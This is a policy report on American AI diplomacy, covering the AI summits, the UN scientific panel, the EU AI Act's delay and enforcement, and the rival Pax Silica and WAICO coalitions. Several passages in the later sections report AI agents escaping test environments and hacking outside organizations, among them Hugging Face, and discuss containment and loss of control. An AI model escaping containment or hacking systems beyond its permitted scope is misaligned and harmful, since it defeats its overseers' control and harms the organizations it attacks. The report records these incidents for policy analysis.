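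Tariff threats can win promises, but the promises in these deals mostly stop partners from taxing or restricting American companies. It would be harder to use threats to make another country test its models in a way that American law does not require, because that country could reasonably ask why its companies should do more than their American competitors. A country may also abandon a promise made under threat once the threat ends.

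The United States has diluted or blocked rules abroad without regulating strictly at home. Safe Harbor diluted a European privacy rule for 15 years, and the WTO moratorium kept customs duties off electronic transmissions for 28. This approach suits a government that mainly wants fewer rules abroad, which is the aim of much of the dominance plan's section on international bodies.

A country can block an international rule only while others need its consent. In the WTO, Brazil had the same veto as the United States, and the 67 members that wanted an agreement found a way around it. The EU never needed American consent for its privacy law. A veto also can't get other countries to adopt a rule. If Washington wants them to screen orders for synthetic DNA, as its AI plan proposes for federally funded research at home, it will have to persuade them, and a working American requirement would help.

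## The United States at the AI summits and the United Nations

In March 2024 American diplomats wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Eleven months later the United States refused to sign a mild summit statement that China had signed. Since then the Trump administration has joined some international texts, stayed out of others and repeatedly told the UN that it should have no power over AI. Other governments have mostly continued their work on international AI rules, but they have agreed on very little that is binding.

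### The American role before 2025

The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It had no legal force and did not cover military AI. It encouraged governments to promote testing and safeguards, and it called for helping developing countries use the technology. This call for help probably accounts for much of its support. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on the same kind of help.

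The AI summits began separately from the United Nations in November 2023, when Britain hosted governments at Bletchley Park to discuss threats from the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute that week. During the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set out a plan for a network of such institutes, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting that November.

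The United States did all of this with very little domestic AI law. Biden's executive order was less than five months old when the Assembly adopted the resolution, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. The first Trump administration had even less in place when it worked with allies on the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) credit it for that work in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*, although they severely criticize the current policy. Rotenberg helped draft the principles. A government can evidently lead on nonbinding texts without strict rules at home, as long as it wants a text and is willing to negotiate.

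### Refusing to sign in Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States did not. Britain also refused to sign, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security.

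The statement created no duties. It calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The organizers had the wording ready before Vance spoke. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to EU governments dated three days before the summit opened, presents the text as ready for adoption. There is no sign that the American refusal changed the text, but future hosts did learn from it what it would take to get an American signature.

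### "Centralized control" at the Security Council

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have 40 experts and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring together all member states. Neither body could make rules, and the Assembly required the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive".

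Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed the Security Council on 24 September. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The General Assembly still launched the Global Dialogue the next day. At the Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

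According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Kratsios described an ambition to make American AI the global benchmark and to help partners build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. He dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The Stimson Center noticed a clear change of tone from earlier American statements. It also found governments divided over whether the Security Council should have any role in AI, so the United States was not alone in doubting that the Council was the right place for this work.

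Supporters welcomed the speech as a defence of American independence. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The UN had no power to do so, and governments could ignore the findings and meetings produced by the bodies it had just created. Axios (2025) raised the concern that the United States might be outside any future agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

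### Signing in New Delhi

A year after Paris, the United States signed the closing declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China, as endorsers, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

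The signature and the speech are compatible, because the declaration places almost no demands on governments. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Governments "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a guide to workforce training. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, even as the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, instead treated the American endorsement as a sign of the text's weakness, in the report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026).

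The Delhi declaration omits several words from the Paris statement that the administration dislikes. It calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and does not contain the words "safe", "inclusive" or "ethical". India's own plans had included safety and inclusion. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published on 8 February, lists the summit's working groups, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

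*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy, reports a similar change to one of the summit's projects. A planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. DGA Group thinks negotiators softened parts of the text "under external pressure" but does not say who applied it.

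That pressure most likely came from the United States. Kratsios attacked "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" in his speech, and India wanted an American signature after the embarrassment of the American refusal in Paris. But no public document records an American request, and Britain had also refused to sign in Paris. Whoever asked, the bargaining was over before the summit began. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, differs from the final version only in small spelling and grammar corrections.

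India dropped some wording and got a declaration that both the United States and China signed. The EU endorsed it too, but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects, which it thought duplicated the UN's work. The United States also issued a separate joint declaration with India that was closer to its own views, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported.

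### Did Washington drive out the word "safety"?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the AI summits from existential risks at Bletchley to the practical effects of AI, which became the main topic in New Delhi. Much of the accompanying change in vocabulary came from governments other than the United States, and some of it happened while Biden was still president.

| New wording | When | Who chose it | American part in it |
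|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit becomes AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | None known |
| "Action" enters the summit's title | 2024, before Trump's election | France | None known |
| British AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | February 2025, three days after Vance's speech | Britain | Possible |
| US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | June 2025 | United States | Direct |
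| "Impact" enters the summit's title | By September 2025 | India | None known |
| "Safe" becomes "Secure" in the Delhi declaration | By 10 February 2026 | Governments negotiating the text | Likely but unproven |

In India's case, the new emphasis on impact and the loss of the word "safe" were separate changes. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) uses "Impact" in the summit's title and "Safe & Trusted AI" for one of the summit's themes. The word "safe" was dropped later, in the negotiations over the declaration.

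Hosts had their own reasons to move away from safety. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted recognition as a leader of developing countries. The number of participating countries also grew, from 27 in 2023 to more than 100 in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Few of the newcomers have frontier AI developers, and many fear missing out on AI altogether. Before the first UN dialogue in 2026, organizers asked governments, companies, academics and campaigners for their priorities. Only governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

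Many governments already wanted to go in the direction the American delegation was pushing, so the summits would probably have become large fairs for AI investment and development even without the dominance policy. A different administration might have kept a serious discussion of dangerous capabilities going within them. In New Delhi, that discussion took place mostly at side events, according to DGA Group, and governments made no concrete progress on common tests for frontier models.

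Kratsios called the change in vocabulary from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", but thought it might be largely cosmetic because "a general atmosphere of fear" persisted in too many forums.

The administration accepts the word "safety" when it concerns children. In June 2026 Trump joined the other G7 leaders in France in adopting nine declarations. One called for a safer internet for minors, with AI systems suited to a child's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. It also favoured harmonized rules across the G7 over separate national ones. The United States therefore objects mainly to international rules about the dangers of powerful models, rather than to all international rules.

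### The UN dialogue and the scientific panel

The United States tried to stop the scientific panel, but in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system of AI governance, and the EU warned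 against a race to the bottom.

The panel presented its first report at the session. It estimated that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

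Neither the report nor the meeting resembled the central control that American officials had warned about. The more realistic worry was that the dialogue would achieve too little. Tanner and colleagues summarize a closed discussion in which some experts found the Geneva debates abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year mandate. The experts agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of progress.

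The United States could not stop the UN from building a shared account of the evidence on AI risks, because the General Assembly decides such matters by majority vote. But that account changes little unless the countries with the most advanced developers act on it, and the United States, which has about three quarters of the computing power, voted against creating the panel.

### The "globalist scheme" speech

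Trump took the argument to the General Assembly himself on 22 September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Just before the Assembly opened, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

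Guterres, who spoke before Trump, said that the countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, and he proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. Trump answered that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming, and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

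The president acknowledged that "we have to be careful". He also wanted to rename the technology "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the United States would watch AI closely through the Justice Department. Prosecutors can act when someone breaks a law, but no federal law yet required developers to test their models or report accidents.

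### Two developers ask the Security Council for rules

The next day France convened the Security Council to discuss the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control over it. The chief executives of the two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the Council for much of what the US president had just rejected. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings at the session that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

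Amodei proposed starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that others were keeping them, agree on common standards for testing models, and set up a global warning system. Altman wanted governments and companies to share reports of dangerous incidents quickly. He added that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Earlier that month, both executives had publicly backed a slower pace for the whole industry.

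Kratsios replied that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him. He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the world could not leave disaster prevention to them. He said Britain will seek a single set of global standards for safe development when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

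Other governments objected that safety rules might harm them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and cliques that force countries to take sides, and he recommended open-source models. Pakistan's foreign minister said that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was a founding member of WAICO, the organization China launched that July. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets the Pakistani remark as aimed at American chip export controls, or at rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones.

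The session made it harder to argue that American industry is united against international rules, but it gave Amodei and Altman no obvious way to get such rules. The United States can veto a Security Council resolution, and the G20 works by consensus, so Miliband's standards would need American agreement too. The morning after the session, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Yet his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This is a limited form of the sharing that Guterres and Altman wanted, but the administration preferred to arrange it with one rival instead of through the UN.

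### The administration's case

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the American argument in New Delhi. He said that a focus on speculative risks holds back competition, protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view people had abandoned out of fear. He also said that bureaucracies created in the name of safety could make governments more likely to use AI for "tyrannical control".

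In the second part of his argument, about sovereignty, Kratsios said that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his account, a country gains real independence by owning and using the best technology available. He dismissed the international efforts he opposed as either empty gestures or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He did not oppose all regulation, and said that domestic rules for particular uses and industries would give people confidence in AI and give companies certainty.

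Some people outside the administration support its argument that heavy-handed safety rules protect the leading companies. Roytburg notes that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few well-funded companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his engineers tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's runaway models, the closed models' safeguards blocked them. The engineers turned to an open Chinese model instead. His story counts against both heavy-handed safety rules and the claim that American AI is the one that keeps its users in control.

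Kratsios overstated the comparison with nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl created much of the fear he regrets, so better safety might have helped the industry grow. His argument for local rules is also hard to reconcile with the administration's campaign to override state AI laws, and local rules do not protect against accidents abroad.

The fear of central control is more reasonable than the texts suggest. None of them gave an international body power over a government, but weak agreements can grow into strict ones, as the ozone agreements did within two years. An administration that expects the same to happen with AI, and thinks it would be a mistake, has a reason to object early. But by objecting from outside, it gives up the chance to shape the rules that other countries write, a chance Reagan's negotiators had in 1987.

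Other governments have also invoked sovereignty against American dominance. In New Delhi the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that neither France nor India wanted to depend on a "totally U.S." or a "totally Chinese" model. Hickok and Rotenberg see this as a predictable backlash against a policy that treats allies as customers. They expect the United States to win some deals for data centres and chips but lose credibility in the longer run. So far there is better evidence for the deals than for the lost credibility, since many governments that talk about sovereignty still buy American technology.

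### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

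The United States had proposed a slower, five-year path to a non-binding agreement. It failed to get that timetable or to rule out a treaty, but it avoided a commitment to one with help from Russia, which also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so every other government had to settle for terms that Washington and Moscow would accept. The consensus rule gave the United States much more power than it had in the General Assembly vote on the scientific panel.

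The dominance policy explains little of the US opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons, since the Biden administration also opposed one. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a nonbinding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 countries joined. Under Trump, the United States has become less willing to support even nonbinding commitments. In February 2026 it declined to endorse a voluntary declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, although it had backed the documents from the series' two previous summits.

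On autonomous weapons, the United States does have a domestic rule to offer other countries. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have long presented it as proof that a state can control these weapons without a treaty. Trump's security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the new version weakens the requirement for human judgment, American negotiators will find it harder to persuade the experts in Geneva that national rules are enough.

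## The EU AI Act under American pressure

The EU AI Act is the strictest AI law that American frontier developers face in any large market where they sell. US officials have criticized it and threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules more generally. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, most of them by 16 months. Days later it began enforcing the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Most of the leading developers are American.

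### Two sets of duties

The Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. One set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also test them for risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

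The other set covers high-risk uses of AI, whoever built the underlying model. These include choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding on loans and helping the police. AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties affect many more companies than the first set does, and a large share of those companies are European.

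The dates in the table come from a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| What applies | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
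| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Act states most duties in general terms, so companies need detailed guidance on how to meet them. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. For high-risk uses, companies were supposed to follow technical standards, but the European standards bodies did not finish them in time.

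### American pressure since 2025

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance attacked the EU's laws on privacy and online platforms as well as AI regulation in general. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In the week of Vance's speech, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying EU legislators were unlikely to agree on it.

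In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels also wrote to the Commission to criticize the draft code of practice. When the Commission confirmed the final version that August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

Trade gave Washington more leverage. In a joint trade statement that month, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU did not agree to change the AI Act. Within days Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the United States could lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. After the EU fined Google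 $1 billion in July 2026 under its law on digital markets, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and the rules for online platforms and digital markets. The AI Act was a secondary target, which makes it harder to trace changes in the Act to any particular threat.

American companies lobbied too. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called for a pause in the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, while Google signed it but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

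### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act and two related laws. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

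The official explanation for the delay is that the arrangements for compliance were not ready. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities. It adds that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing companies' costs.

EU legislators were unlikely to cite American pressure in the law as a reason for the delay, but other evidence supports the official account. The standards bodies were originally due to finish in April 2025. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, also gives the lack of standards and guidelines as a reason for the delay. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the second missed deadline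 and that several countries had not yet named the bodies to enforce the rules.

Late standards only partly explain the length of the delay. The Commission had proposed to start the duties some months after the standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member governments made those dates fixed. Companies gained certainty, but they will keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

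Europe's worry about its competitiveness, which predates Trump's return to office, helps explain this generosity. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, listed heavy digital regulation among the reasons European technology companies were falling behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems shortly before the Commission published its proposal.

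The timing is also consistent with American pressure. The Commission changed its position between July and November 2025, and the trade statement and Trump's tariff threat both came in those months. Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the proposal, too late to have influenced it.

But the content of the omnibus suggests that Washington was not the main cause. The obvious way to placate the administration would have been to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American frontier developers. The EU left those duties alone. It also extended the AI Office's authority over products that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. (A large developer may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, so this was not purely a tougher rule.)

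The EU also added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. It came after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people.

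The omnibus did help American companies in smaller ways. Those that already sold generative AI in Europe got four extra months to put machine-readable marks on its output, and those that sell hiring software benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules. European manufacturers got a more lasting concession, because most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, although the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law.

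Late standards were probably the immediate cause of the delay, and concern about European companies made governments willing to grant a long one. American pressure may have strengthened the case for lighter rules, but the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties without it. Correspondence linking the omnibus to the tariff talks would be a good reason to give that pressure more weight.

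Tanner and colleagues compare the European deferral with Trump's two voluntary, security-focused orders of June 2026. Both governments eased the burden on companies that summer, but the European duties are still law and have a starting date, while the American orders created no comparable duties for developers.

### Which American developers signed the code

The code has three chapters. The first gives providers a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* explains that developers who follow this chapter must set up a framework to identify and reduce risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

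The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. According to Kroet (2025), Meta argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Kroet also reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has given up the easiest way of showing that it does.

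The signatures are weaker evidence of European influence than they appear. Developers who sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so even a company that disliked the Act had reason to sign. The code also has limited legal force. Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and in the omnibus the EU gave up a power to approve the code through a formal legal act. Still, six large American companies signed while their own government was objecting to the code, evidently because they thought the benefits in Europe outweighed any displeasure in Washington.

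### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that the Act's duties on general-purpose AI applied, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Before that changed, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had caused alarm about cyberattacks, and the company did not agree to share it until June 2026.

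On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation of New York's law. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information or giving misleading answers.

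The Commission prepared to use these powers but signalled patience. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies, including American and Chinese ones. But the AI Office said its preferred first step would be "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will decide whether companies take the code seriously.

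The Commission has been more active in those months than the talk of dialogue suggested. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials were already in talks with the two companies in July because AI agents from both had hacked other organizations during tests. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) noted two days later that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct.

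By October the office had turned to the two companies' incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, officials asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

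On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

#### Does the Act cover accidents during tests?

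Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal difficulty of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the two incidents are outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. That duty would mean little if everything a developer did before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hacked any organization based in the EU, because the Act addresses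 risks to Europe.

The result will depend partly on facts that neither company has fully disclosed, such as whether the escaped models were versions of products already on sale. A final result may take years, because a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

American pressure has so far not stopped enforcement. The Commission sent its first requests for documents about a month after Trump's latest tariff threat. It had not fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI by early December, but four months is a short time for a new regulator with few staff. Imposing a large fine on an American developer would test its resolve much more than these requests did.

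### Do American developers follow European rules at home?

American companies have promised to follow European rules for the models they sell in Europe. OpenAI says it has worked closely with the Commission, and Google says it will meet all the rules that apply to it. Whether those rules also change how the companies behave in the United States depends on the rule.

Safety testing is the most likely case of the Brussels effect. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe will usually sell the same model to Americans, who also benefit from the test. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and the experts who wrote the code drew on such practices. California's law now requires such frameworks too. The Act has therefore probably changed who can punish a developer for poor testing more than it has changed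 the testing itself.

The evidence on training data is worse for the EU. So far, leading developers do not seem to be fully following its rule on publishing summaries of their training data, even in Europe. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face had published detailed templates. The summaries may improve, since this was before the Commission could fine anyone. Good summaries would inform Americans too, because they can be read anywhere.

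Companies can limit their compliance with other rules to Europe. For example, a company can tell only its European users that they are talking to a chatbot. Meta has gone further by not licensing some of its Llama models to companies based in the EU. In Meta's case, European regulation affected which products Europeans could use but left the American version unchanged. No company has to follow the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027.

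The planned investigations could have a larger effect inside the United States than any of these rules, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development there. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers internal tests, both companies may have to change how they contain their models during those tests, which no US federal law requires. If the research exemption protects them, the EU will have much less influence over what they do before a model is ready for sale.

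## Two rival coalitions: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each founded a coalition on AI. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of governments that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025, is a treaty organization that mainly promises developing countries help using AI. Neither coalition requires developers to test their models or report accidents. Both coalitions could still affect international rules, because a government that depends on one country for its technology may come to support that country's position on regulation.

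| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Nonbinding declaration, December 2025 | Treaty, July 2026, which needs three ratifications to take effect |
| Members | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at first, 38 by November 2026 |
| Money | $250 million that the State Department intends to spend, plus private investment | Annual dues, plus outside contributions that the council approves |
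| Members' duties | None in law | Pay dues and give a year's notice before leaving |
| What members receive | Joint projects on supply chains, and a promise to try to provide access to advanced technology | Training, help in finding suppliers, and a vote in the council |
| Safety | One mention of "trustworthy systems" | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI as an aim, with no required tests |

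### What the founding texts require

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments mostly "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Their closest statement to a promise about technology is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration does not name China, but it repeats familiar American complaints about China when it stresses the need to act against overcapacity and dumping and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

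At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate text that deals with regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signers "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That goes further than the statement, which does not mention strict regulation or ask anyone to repeal a law. They also want "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", wording that echoes the change from "safe" to "secure" in the New Delhi declaration four months earlier.

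The joint statement counts in favour of the dominance policy, because Washington persuaded 34 governments to endorse its approach even though the US had no federal AI law. But the endorsement committed them to very little. The EU joined Pax Silica itself on 25 June, according to the European Commission, and less than six weeks later it began enforcing the AI Act against American developers.

WAICO's agreement is a treaty, so it has more legal weight. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined it article by article (2026). Members want to spread access to AI, build a "non-discriminatory environment" for its development and deal with its risks together. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons. It also makes WAICO responsible for coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards, which could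 eventually matter for safety.

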